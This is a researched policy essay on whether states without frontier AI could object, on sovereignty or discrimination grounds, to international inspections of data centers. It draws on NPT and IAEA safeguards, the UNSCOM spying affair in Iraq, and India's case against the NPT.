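# Sovereignty and discrimination objections to international AI verification by states without frontier AI

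## Nuclear inspections and proposals for AI inspections

International verification means checking that states keep the agreements they have signed. The methods range from satellite photography, which needs nobody's permission, to inspections inside factories. Some researchers want international limits on the most dangerous kinds of artificial intelligence (AI). They expect these limits to need inspections too, mainly of data centers, which house the specialized chips that AI models run on. So far there are only proposals, and no AI inspection treaty is in force.

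A treaty on AI inspections would probably need the consent of many states that have no leading AI company. Most of the strongest models come from the United States and China. Governments elsewhere could object that foreign inspectors on their soil infringe their sovereignty, and that the rules discriminate by binding latecomers more tightly than leaders. Governments have made both complaints about the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) for decades, so the nuclear record is the natural place to look for evidence.

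### Two classes of state

The NPT dates from 1968 and divides its members by a cut-off date. A nuclear-weapon state is one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, whatever its technical ability. In the text that the UN's disarmament office publishes, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the promises that matter here are these:

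- Article I: nuclear-weapon states will not hand nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a non-nuclear-weapon state to get them.
- Article II: non-nuclear-weapon states will not receive, make or otherwise acquire such weapons.
- Article III: non-nuclear-weapon states will accept international inspection of all their nuclear material in peaceful use.
- Article IV: all parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and will help one another to use it.
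- Article VI: all parties will negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race and to disarm.
- Article X: a party may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

Article III of the NPT requires only non-nuclear-weapon states to accept inspectors. The five nuclear-weapon states have opened some civilian facilities of their choosing under voluntary-offer agreements, but the treaty does not require them to. Their main obligation, the Article VI commitment to pursue disarmament negotiations, has no inspectors or fixed deadline. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, which also extended the different obligations of the two groups.

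### How safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organization in Vienna, conducts nuclear inspections. Its accounting, monitoring and inspections are called safeguards, and the procedure resembles a financial audit. Each non-nuclear-weapon state must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on a model text from the early 1970s. The model text appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

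The state first sets up a national system to account for its nuclear material, tells the IAEA what it has and where, and supplies the design of each facility. It then reports changes, such as material that arrives, leaves or gets used up. The model text weights material by how useful it would be for a bomb. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the number of "effective kilograms" is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, which is the share of the isotope uranium-235. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium at 20 percent make one effective kilogram (25 × 0.2² = 1), as do 2,500 kilograms at 2 percent. Any place that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram counts as a facility.

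IAEA inspectors then check the declaration through several kinds of visit. Ad hoc inspections check a state's initial report and its international transfers. Routine inspections, the most frequent kind, may be scheduled or made at short notice, but inspectors may visit only "strategic points", the places in a facility through which nuclear material should flow. If the agency judges a state's information inadequate, it may carry out a special inspection, a power it has seldom used. On site, inspectors audit the books, measure the material, take samples, and install seals and cameras. They look for "material unaccounted for", the difference between the amount recorded and the amount found. In 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 verification visits in 191 states and kept nearly 1,400 cameras in place, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience,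 shared responsibility* (2026).

The inspected state keeps some control. Under the model text, the IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and it must protect commercial and industrial secrets. If the state considers a design especially sensitive, inspectors must be ready to study it on the state's premises. The agency also needs the state's consent to the inspectors it assigns, though the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors may take up repeated refusals.

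Each year the IAEA reports what it could and could not conclude about each state. The Board also takes the final step, in which it may find a state in non-compliance based on the IAEA's reports. It did so with Iran in June 2025. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States cited that decision a year later in a joint statement, published by the UK government as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

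Nuclear inspections are a light burden for many states. A state with little or no nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which simplifies the procedure, and 99 states had one in operation in June 2025. But thirteen of those protocols still used an old text that suspends the IAEA's right to verify anything in the country, and the agency no longer draws any conclusion about those states.

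### What the Additional Protocol adds

For about two decades, inspectors concentrated on whether states' declarations were correct and did little to find out whether they were complete. According to *Is the Additional Protocol 'Optional'?* (2011), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, the assumption was that a secret program would be detectable through missing material or misuse of a declared plant. The discovery of Iraq's clandestine weapons program in 1991 showed that a secret program might have no visible link to the declared one. The IAEA could adopt some remedies, such as satellite imagery and environmental sampling, under its existing powers, but it concluded that others, above all wider access to a state's nuclear industry, needed new legal authority. Its Board agreed on a model Additional Protocol in 1997.

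Suppose a non-nuclear-weapon state makes reactor fuel at a single site, which has a production hall, a guarded store and a separate machine shop that has never held uranium.

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement alone, a state declares its uranium and the design of the plant. Inspectors visit the plant's hall and storage area, weigh the material, check the seals and compare the accounting records. Routine inspections don't include the machine shop because it is not a strategic point. If workers there were making parts for a secret enrichment plant, inspectors could find the uranium accounts in perfect order and not discover the work.

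With an Additional Protocol in force, the state must also send a map of the site and describe the use of each building, including the machine shop. Inspectors already at the site on a routine visit can enter the shop on as little as two hours' notice. In most other cases they must give at least 24 hours' notice. They may look around, examine records, measure radiation and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. Beyond the site, the state must report on its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. The IAEA can also take samples at places the state never declared if it thinks this necessary.

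However, the model protocol bars the agency from checking all this information "mechanistically or systematically". Inspectors need a reason, such as an inconsistency in what the state has reported. The state may also insist on managed access, which means agreed limits, such as covered equipment or a restricted route, that protect secrets unrelated to compliance.

States decide for themselves whether to sign an Additional Protocol. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements in force in June 2025, 47 of which had no Additional Protocol in force. The 2011 NTI article argued that states are less free to refuse than they seem, because the protocol only spells out a duty they accepted when they joined the NPT, which is to let the IAEA verify that no nuclear material stays hidden. But the parties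 to the NPT had agreed in 2010 that concluding a protocol is each state's sovereign decision.

The IAEA can draw broader conclusions about states that have an Additional Protocol. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. It was still evaluating whether 61 others had anything undeclared. For 31 states with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol, its conclusion covered only the material they had declared. For the five nuclear-weapon states, its conclusion covered "selected facilities".

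### Why AI proposals center on compute

Anyone designing AI inspections has to decide what to count. An AI model needs data, algorithms and compute, the processing power that trains and runs it. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but compute comes in physical chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that this makes compute the easiest of the three to control verifiably, especially because specialized chips far outperform ordinary ones at AI work. The supply chain for these chips is also narrow, which leaves fewer places to watch. Compute can serve as a rough measure of danger too, since the most capable models have tended to be those that took the most compute to train. A treaty could therefore set a compute threshold above which a developer must declare its work or admit inspectors.

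Chips thus play the role in AI verification that uranium and plutonium play in nuclear safeguards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared uses of compute from making sure there are no undeclared ones, as nuclear safeguards separate the correctness of a state's declarations from their completeness.

The comparison with nuclear inspections has limits. A kilogram of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was in 1970, but better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips every year, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Many chips can also be used both to train new models and to run existing ones, and inspectors cannot tell which use is happening by counting chips.

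It is also unclear how small a data center would have to be to escape inspection. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a state trying to cheat could spread one large training run over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small sites. Harack and colleagues make the pessimistic assumption that spreading the work this way loses almost no efficiency, so they include small data centers from the start. The threshold matters to states without frontier AI because lowering it would subject data centers in more countries to inspection, including some countries whose companies could not train a frontier model.

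### What an inspector would do at a data center

The basic visit would need no new technology. Inspectors would count the chips and compare the total with the declaration, examine chips for tampering, audit the site's security and install cameras. MIRI's *Summary*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's March 2026 digest of Scher and Thiergart's work, lists these tasks. The institute is a nonprofit that favors halting the development of more powerful AI. The cameras would serve much the same purpose as IAEA seals, by alerting inspectors if declared chips leave the building.

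To learn what the chips are computing, verifiers need a further method, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator logs everything its chips do. Verifiers check the log, add up the work they can confirm, and determine whether the remaining chip time could hide a forbidden training run. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days (10,000 × 24 × 30). If verifiers can confirm how 6.9 million were used, 300,000 remain unexplained. A forbidden run that needs 2 million chip-hours would not fit. But ten such data centers would together leave 3 million unexplained, and a run spread across all ten would fit. Small gaps add up, as they do with material unaccounted for in a fuel plant, so a verifier would have to total the unexplained chip-hours across a whole country or several countries.

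Confirming the log is the delicate part, because an honest check could expose a company's code, data or model, all of which would be valuable to rivals. Several methods aim to avoid this. Verifiers could re-run a sample of the declared work and see whether the results match. Harack and colleagues would do this in a mutually verified data center, a facility that all sides have examined and trust not to leak. Its computations would reveal to the verifier little more than whether the rules had been kept. Devices on the cables between chips could record traffic for confidential analysis, and power meters could show whether a site's energy use fits the work it reports. A cruder option is to limit how much data can pass in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still be used to answer users' questions but would be of little use in a large training run spread over many sites. Inspectors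 would need physical access to confirm such a limit, but would not have to see any code.

Some checks don't require inspectors on site. A chip could confirm its rough location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. However, a well-equipped government could extract the secret key that identifies the chip and make it seem to be somewhere else. Satellites and intelligence services can follow the construction of data centers and power plants, but they reveal little about what the chips inside are doing. Baker and colleagues also rely on protected channels for whistleblowers and interviews with staff. Both methods have precedents in other fields and need little new technology, but their value depends on how many employees know of a violation and how loyal those employees are to the people responsible.

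Little of the less intrusive verification technology exists yet. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think most methods need years of research, though they estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-proof monitoring device for existing chips in under two years. Baker and colleagues expect that, until there is substantial progress, a determined state could get around both the chip-based methods and the attached devices. These studies rely on earlier literature and conversations with experts rather than tests, so they show what might work but not how it would fare against a government trying to cheat.

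Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspection can often substitute for verification technology that is still immature. If they are right, a treaty concluded soon would send more inspectors into data centers than one concluded later, and the demands on sovereignty would be heaviest at the start. They wrote with frontier states in mind, framing their work as a guide to how the United States and China could check on each other. They add that concentrating chips in a few countries, for instance with export controls, would make monitoring easier because fewer governments would have to take part. States whose access to chips is restricted by those controls may not see this as an advantage.

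### Four features of intrusiveness

Governments that resist inspections usually call them intrusive, and the word covers several different complaints. Here intrusiveness means how far a check reaches into a state's affairs, and it has four features:

- Physical access: which places inspectors or their equipment may enter.
- Information revealed: what outsiders learn, including things that have no bearing on compliance.
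- Frequency: how often checks take place, and with how little warning.
- Freedom to go beyond declared sites: whether inspectors may look in places the state has not listed.

The instruments described so far differ on all four. The last three rows of the table describe proposals, and a treaty would have to settle their details.

| Check | Physical access | Information revealed | Frequency | Beyond declared sites |
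|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | Strategic points in declared facilities | Facility designs and material accounts | Scheduled or short-notice visits, with seals and cameras in between | Only by special inspection, which is rare |
| Additional Protocol | Any building on a nuclear site, and other fuel-cycle locations | Also research, mines, equipment exports and ten-year plans | When questions arise, usually at 24 hours' notice, or 2 hours during a visit | Yes, including sampling |
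| Data-center inspection | The halls that hold the chips | Number and type of chips, security arrangements | Visits, plus constant camera coverage | No, unless the treaty adds it |
| Re-running declared work in a mutually verified data center | Some, to install and check equipment | Ideally, only whether the work matches the log | A sample of the work | No |
| Remote location checks on chips | None, once the chips have the feature | The rough location of each chip | Automatic and repeated | Yes, wherever a chip with the feature goes |

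Inspections need not be equally frequent in every state. The IAEA estimates how long each state would need to obtain material for a weapon, and it directs more effort at routes that would take two years or less than at those that would take five or more. The agency says this lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination" because it applies the same method to every state.

A verification design can also reduce one kind of intrusion while increasing another. Cameras spare a state repeated visits but let outsiders watch the site at all hours. Location checks keep foreign inspectors out of the country but reveal to someone abroad roughly where the state's chips are, including those of its army and intelligence services unless the treaty exempts them.

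## Sovereignty as a reason to refuse inspectors

The sovereignty objection disputes whether outsiders should have any authority on a state's territory. It is broader than the complaint that an inspection is too intrusive, which a government can address by bargaining over notice periods or camera placement. Its strength depends on what sovereignty means, and governments use the word loosely.

### Sovereignty in law

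The standard legal definition of sovereignty comes from an arbitration between the Netherlands and the United States over a small island. The arbitrator, in Legal Anthology's *Island of Las Palmas, 1928* (1928), equated sovereignty with independence, meaning a state's exclusive right to perform the functions of a state on its own territory. Searching buildings and questioning employees are such functions.

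Sovereignty also includes freedom from intervention. The International Court of Justice (1986), the UN's main court, explained this rule in Nicaragua's case against the United States over American support for armed rebels. Intervention is unlawful when one state coerces another on matters that the other may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. The Court also cited its 1949 ruling against the United Kingdom, whose navy had swept Albanian waters for mines and claimed a right to secure evidence there. The Court had rejected this claim, partly because only the most powerful states could use such a right.

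The same 1986 judgment holds that only rules a state has accepted can limit its armaments. If this also applies to AI, as seems likely, a state that has signed nothing has no duty to limit its training runs or to show anyone its data centers.

Governments often invoke sovereignty to protect secrecy, security or prestige. What would satisfy a government helps show which of these it is protecting. A government worried about secrecy wants outsiders to learn less, whether or not anyone crosses its border. A satellite photograph can reveal a secret without violating sovereignty, which covers a state's airspace but not orbit. Forced entry into an empty hall would violate sovereignty even though the inspectors learned nothing. A government worried about security fears what an enemy could do with the information, and may object less if the inspectors come from neutral countries. A government worried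 about prestige may admit inspectors as soon as its rivals do. Iran has accompanied refusals of access with complaints about double standards, which concern equality rather than territory.

The popular slogan "sovereign AI" mixes several aims. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, separates control over data centers and cloud services, the ambition to train frontier models at home, and the right to set national rules on AI. Stauffacher proposes binding limits only on the very largest training runs, leaving nearly everything else to each state, and argues that such limits would not meaningfully constrain any country's development. That may be true of the limits, but it is less clear for the checks, because an inspector may have to enter a data center to confirm that nothing inside comes near the threshold.

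### The argument and the reply from consent

Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows:

1. A state decides who may enter its territory in an official role and what they may do there.
2. Inspections give outsiders part of that decision.
3. Inspections therefore infringe the state's sovereignty, and it may refuse them.

Step 1 is settled law. How far step 2 holds depends on the treaty. Under nuclear safeguards, for example, a state can reject a particular inspector but cannot choose the day of a short-notice visit. Step 3 is the weak point because "infringe" can mean either that inspections restrict how a state exercises its sovereignty or that they violate that sovereignty.

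The classic treatment of this difference is the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923). In March 1921 the Wimbledon, an English steamship chartered by a French company, reached Germany's Kiel Canal with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. The canal authorities turned the ship away because Germany had declared itself neutral in the war between Poland and Russia. But the Treaty of Versailles obliged Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with it. Germany argued that a neutral's right to stop war supplies was an essential part of its sovereignty, which it could not have renounced in advance.

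The judges rejected this. They agreed that a treaty restricts how a state may use its sovereign rights, but declined to call that an abandonment of sovereignty, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". They pointed to the Suez and Panama canals, where states had accepted restrictions that were meant to be permanent. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 1986, when it found that a state could bind itself by agreement even on how it holds elections.

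The argument that signing a treaty is itself an exercise of sovereignty works well against a state that joins and later shuts out the inspectors. It is much weaker against a state that has never joined, because declining a treaty is also an exercise of sovereignty. Anyone who wants such a state to sign has to give it a reason to do so.

A state also consents only to what the treaty's terms cover. The Permanent Court of International Justice accepted that a clause limiting sovereignty should be read narrowly in case of doubt, though not so narrowly as to contradict its plain words. The German judge, Schücking (1923), dissented and wanted rights under such clauses to limit the territorial state "as little as possible". If an AI treaty promised access only to "data centers", a government could argue that it did not cover the substation next door or the office where engineers keep the logs.

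### Consent under pressure

The Wimbledon case is an awkward precedent for the idea that states consent freely to treaties, because Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles after losing a war, while the victors were threatening to resume fighting. However, Germany's lawyers did not dispute the treaty's validity, and the judges enforced it like any other.

Later law gives a weak state some protection. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO 1980), a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. A state's consent is also void if it was obtained by threatening its negotiator personally. The convention does not mention threats to trade or technology. The United Nations Conference on the Law of Treaties, which adopted the convention, condemned economic pressure to conclude treaties in a separate *Declaration on the Prohibition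 of Military, Political or Economic Coercion*, but the declaration does not make such treaties void.

The Nicaragua case supports the same conclusion. The United States had stopped economic aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 percent and imposed a trade embargo, but the International Court of Justice could not regard these measures as a breach of the rule against intervention. So a state that signed an AI treaty to keep its supply of chips would probably have given valid consent.

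A state that agrees to inspections may not have consented freely. If a supplier offers it chips that it could not otherwise have bought, on condition that it accepts inspections, the state can decline and be no worse off. But if the supplier threatens to stop selling chips that the state's banks and hospitals already depend on, declining would do serious harm, and the state's signature is little evidence of what its government thinks of inspectors. Export controls make the two situations hard to separate, because the governments that restrict chip sales also decide what counts as a normal supply.

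Some proposals involve pressuring states to sign. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the members of NATO and China sign first and expects them to press other states to follow, because AI puts all of humanity at risk, including people in countries that develop none. This is a serious argument for pressure, since a country that hosts a dangerous training run also endangers people who never agreed to it. But it doesn't make a pressured state's consent any freer, and a government that signs unwillingly has good reason to read its obligations narrowly and to leave when the pressure eases.

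### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

The main evidence for the fear that inspectors spy comes from Iraq. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) began work there in 1991, under the truce Iraq accepted after its defeat in the Gulf War, to verify the destruction of Iraq's missiles and its chemical and biological weapons. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and according to TIME they gradually went from monitoring to spying to find what it was hiding. At one point an operative of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency entered Iraq as a member of an UNSCOM team.

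Two separate eavesdropping operations became public in early 1999. In January, Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that the United States had listened on and off for nearly three years to the coded radio messages of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces, using equipment that UN inspectors had secretly installed.

The Clinton administration confirmed much of this and said that UNSCOM had asked for the help and UN resolutions called for it, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. The United States gave UNSCOM's leaders the messages relevant to disarmament and kept other material for itself. In *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999), officials said the intelligence was a byproduct of the inspectors' work and denied any joint effort to overthrow Saddam Hussein. They also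 blamed Iraq for using the same units to guard its president and its illicit weapons. Newspapers, citing sources in the UN Secretary-General's office, reported that the intelligence had helped the United States choose targets for the December 1998 air strikes.

The second story was more damaging. In 1996, American technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. The Washington Post reported in March 1999 that they had hidden antennas in it to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. If the report was right, Springer notes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, UNSCOM did not know about this operation, which had nothing to do with banned weapons. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reported that a White House spokesman acknowledged intelligence gathering in support of UNSCOM but would not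 discuss whether the United States had hidden the operation from UNSCOM. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and both men who had led UNSCOM denied knowing about it. The evidence for the hidden antennas is weaker than for the radio operation because it rests on unnamed officials and unpublished documents.

The effect on later inspections is hard to measure. Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, before either story appeared, although accusations of American interference were already circulating. The stories made it harder to restart the work. Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished. A UN panel advised it to use UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments, but wanted monitoring to be, if anything, more intrusive. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission staffed by UN employees, and Iraq did not admit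 its inspectors until November 2002. Annan and UNSCOM's two leaders worried that the affair would hamper verification of future arms control agreements.

Hidden antennas would also defeat the argument that inspections respect sovereignty when a state consents to them, because a state that accepts a camera has not agreed to whatever else the supplier built into it. AI verification would depend heavily on cameras, devices on network cables and special features in chips. The companies and agencies best able to build these are in frontier states, and a compute-poor state may not have the engineers to take them apart and check them.

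### The superpowers' dispute of 1963

The Soviet Union raised the same fear, although it was a nuclear superpower and the inspections would have applied equally to its rival. In early 1963 it was negotiating with the United States over a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Each additional visit would give more assurance but also another opportunity for espionage.

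Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt each government would accept, not the results of technical calculations. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

Positions like these can change. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted very intrusive inspections in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. A later treaty banning all nuclear tests has a worldwide network of remote sensors, though it has not entered into force. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) cites both treaties as models and argues that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political rather than technical. But the missile treaty was between equals, and each side got to see the other's arsenal.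 A state without frontier AI would gain much less from a reciprocal right to inspect.

### What inspectors might learn in a data center

No government has yet had to answer a request for AI inspections, so any account of how the objection would apply to them is inference. A data center is in one respect more sensitive than a fuel plant, because it holds other people's information. The same building may contain a company's unreleased model, a hospital's patient records and the work of an intelligence service. The patients have not agreed to let foreign inspectors near their records. If a foreign company runs the building, authority over it is also divided.

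Even a bare list of sites can be dangerous. Stauffacher describes how data centers in the Gulf were attacked during hostilities in June 2026 on the grounds that they supported one side's military operations. The outages spread to banks and payment systems in neighboring states that had no part in the conflict. A record of which halls are used for military work would help an attacker choose targets, as the newspapers said the Iraqi intelligence had done.

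### Managed access

Managed access, which the Additional Protocol already allows, is the usual answer to such worries. The state identifies what it needs to protect, the inspectors explain what they need to find out, and the two sides look for a way to answer the inspectors' questions without exposing the secret. Staff might cover equipment, restrict the route, or let inspectors pick a few machines at random instead of examining all of them. The Additional Protocol requires that these limits must not prevent the IAEA from obtaining credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there.

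Daley proposes using managed access sparingly in an agreement between the United States and China. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips. A jointly run secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for managed access only if the evidence suggested a violation. Inspectors would visit rarely, but a request for access would amount to an accusation.

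Any computing that a state closes to inspectors adds to the amount that verifiers cannot explain. In a data center with 10,000 chips, for example, companies might use 8,500, the tax and health authorities 1,000 and an intelligence service 500. If inspectors can check only the companies' work, the other 1,500 chips leave 1.08 million chip-hours unexplained in 30 days (1,500 × 24 × 30). Two months of unexplained use would be enough for a forbidden training run that needs 2 million chip-hours. Limiting how much data passes between small groups of the government's chips would reduce how much of their computing could go toward such a run.

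Better technology will not necessarily weaken this objection. Daley warns that improvements in AI analysis help verifiers detect violations but also infer things they were never meant to know. A government that agrees to share its power readings today cannot be sure what others could deduce from them in five years.

Managed access therefore answers much of the worry about secrecy and some of that about security. It also gives the state a say in how each visit proceeds. But the state must still admit inspectors, so managed access would not satisfy a government that objects to any foreign authority over its data centers.

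### A right to leave

An exit clause addresses another part of the objection, that today's government binds its successors. The clause has to be in the treaty's text because, under the Vienna Convention, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no provision for it, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. In those cases the state must give at least twelve months' notice. A state may also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under strict conditions.

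Finke examines how an agreement that caps the compute used to train AI models might end. States' views of AI are likely to change faster than their views on most subjects, so they will want a plausible way out, and a state that feels trapped is more likely to cheat. Finke therefore makes the preservation of sovereignty one of four tests for an exit rule and ranks it second. Accuracy comes first, meaning that the limits should loosen only when the danger has really fallen. The ratings on these two tests often conflict:

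| Condition for loosening or leaving the agreement | Accuracy | Preservation of sovereignty |
|---|---|---|
| None in the text | Medium | Low |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium |
| Withdrawal by one state after extraordinary events | Low | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium |
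| Conditions that the parties settle later | Not rated | High |

These are one researcher's judgments, not based on asking governments. They also depend on how dangerous states think AI is. Finke assumes that signatories see AI as a danger comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s, and expects sovereignty to matter less to them the more strongly they believe this.

The paper recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any state could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

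A right to withdraw from a verification agreement has drawbacks for the other parties. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, and many parties still do not recognize that withdrawal. The right may also be of little use to the state that holds it, if leaving would mean losing its chip supply. Inspectors would also keep what they had already learned after the state withdrew.

Finke's withdrawal clause is also meant for a different kind of state. The four months come from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so signatories could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would drop the clause. A signatory with little compute might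 want to leave for other reasons, such as evidence of spying or a failure to deliver promised technology, and it would lose the right to leave once the leading states no longer needed that right. The five-year limit would still give it some leverage, since the parties have to agree on what comes next. But Finke also suggests a variation that would require the agreement of only some signatories, which would leave the others with terms they had not approved.

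## When unequal treaty rules count as discrimination

A government may accept that inspections are compatible with its sovereignty and still refuse them because other states get easier terms. Different terms are not always unfair. Rich countries pay more toward the UN's budget than poor ones, and hardly anyone calls that discrimination. The NPT is more contentious because the states with the most dangerous weapons have the lightest obligations.

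### Four complaints

Diplomats use "discrimination" for at least four complaints:

- Unequal status: some states may keep what others must forgo. The NPT lets five members keep nuclear weapons and forbids all its other members to have them.
- Unequal burdens: some states undergo more inspection than others. Non-nuclear-weapon states must open all their peaceful nuclear material to the IAEA, while nuclear-weapon states choose what to open.
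- Unequal enforcement: the same breach brings different punishments. India accused China of helping Pakistan toward a bomb in violation of the NPT, and complained that nuclear powers pay no penalty for such help.
- Unequal coverage: some states never joined, so the rules don't bind them. India, Israel and Pakistan have always stayed outside the NPT.

A remedy for one complaint may not address the others. If the five nuclear-weapon states opened every civilian reactor to the IAEA, inspection burdens would be more equal, but the five would still have their weapons. Unequal status is the hardest to remedy because it is part of the treaty's definitions.

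Article IX.3 separates the two classes by a cut-off date of 1 January 1967. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, when it was already too late for a state to qualify by testing a device. Later actions do not change a state's class. India exploded its first device in 1974 and does not qualify, while France could dismantle its last warhead and remain a nuclear-weapon state under the definition. Changing the date would take an amendment. Under Article VIII, in the text from UNODA, an amendment must be approved by a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's Board of Governors.

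### India's case against the treaty

India made the fullest case against this arrangement. Its delegate V.C. Trivedi set out much of it in Geneva on 28 September 1967, five weeks after the United States and the Soviet Union had presented a joint draft. The speech is in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967). Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, restated the case after India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. Together they relied on six premises:

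1. Every state's security counts equally. Trivedi took this from principles that the two superpowers had themselves agreed in 1961, under which no disarmament measure should give any state a military advantage.
2. Existing arsenals are both the main threat and the cause of further spread. British and French delegates had once warned that more countries would build the bomb unless the nuclear powers stopped producing it. France then tested in 1960 and China in 1964.
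3. The treaty restrains only the states without weapons. Trivedi argued that it gave the others a license to produce more, and saw no balance "between a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other".
4. Nuclear weapons deter attack, or at least their owners think so. Singh (1998), in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, asked by what reasoning deterrence would work in the West but not in India.
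5. Many states without weapons have a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. Singh counted only Africa and southern Asia as left out.
6. The inequality is permanent. Singh dated this from 1995, when the parties extended the NPT indefinitely.

Singh concluded that India's security required either worldwide disarmament or "equal and legitimate security for all". Taking a privilege away from those who have it and extending it to everyone else would both satisfy a demand for equality, so equality alone is no reason to prefer one to the other. In 1967 Trivedi wanted to limit the privilege through a treaty under which no state would make any more nuclear weapons. In 1998, under the heading "Join the club", Singh defended India's decision to claim the privilege for itself.

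The premises are also hard to reconcile. The second treats nuclear weapons as a danger to everyone, while the fourth treats them as a source of safety that India was wrongly denied. *India doomsday clock*, a critique in the South Asian magazine Himal, pointed out that India's own doctrine had called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent" and had denied that nuclear weapons were a rational or legitimate way to meet threats. Singh acknowledged the change and described it as a move from moralism toward realism. According to the Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence*, the tests also reflected a widespread public thirst for international recognition, as well as a consensus on security.

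IDSA's *NPT@50*, a study from an Indian defense institute, recounts that Indian delegates spoke of "atomic apartheid" before Singh's essay, during the negotiations of 1967 and 1968. Their complaint was narrower than Singh's. Some engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation, and the United States proposed to sell this as a service instead of letting other countries develop the devices. India wanted the right to develop its own. The difficulty was that a peaceful nuclear device cannot be told apart from a bomb, as Indian officials admitted among themselves.

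### What Indian officials wrote in private

In April 1968 the ambassador M.A. Husain sent India's prime minister a top-secret note on how to present the refusal. Husain (1968), in *Note from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'NPT and Security Assurances'*, listed four public objections: the treaty did not stop the nuclear powers from building more weapons, had no real link to disarmament, would hamper peaceful nuclear energy, and imposed inspections only on states without nuclear weapons. He called India's stand on the first objection "purely tactical", because most governments believed that limits on existing arsenals belonged in a different treaty. But he found it entirely justifiable to press the nuclear powers for early steps toward disarmament.

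The United States and the United Kingdom had offered to open their civilian plants to inspection. Husain considered the offer nearly worthless, since a government can hide anything by assigning it to its weapons program. Yet he advised India to mention the matter only lightly, because pressing it would mainly embarrass the Soviet Union, which refused to make even that offer.

India's leaders kept the tactical argument anyway. The delegation's instructions from the same month, held in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, were to put "special emphasis" on it. A committee of senior officials also recommended voting for any amendment that strengthened the disarmament provisions, then calling it insufficient. IDSA concludes that the government had already decided to refuse the treaty and wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons.

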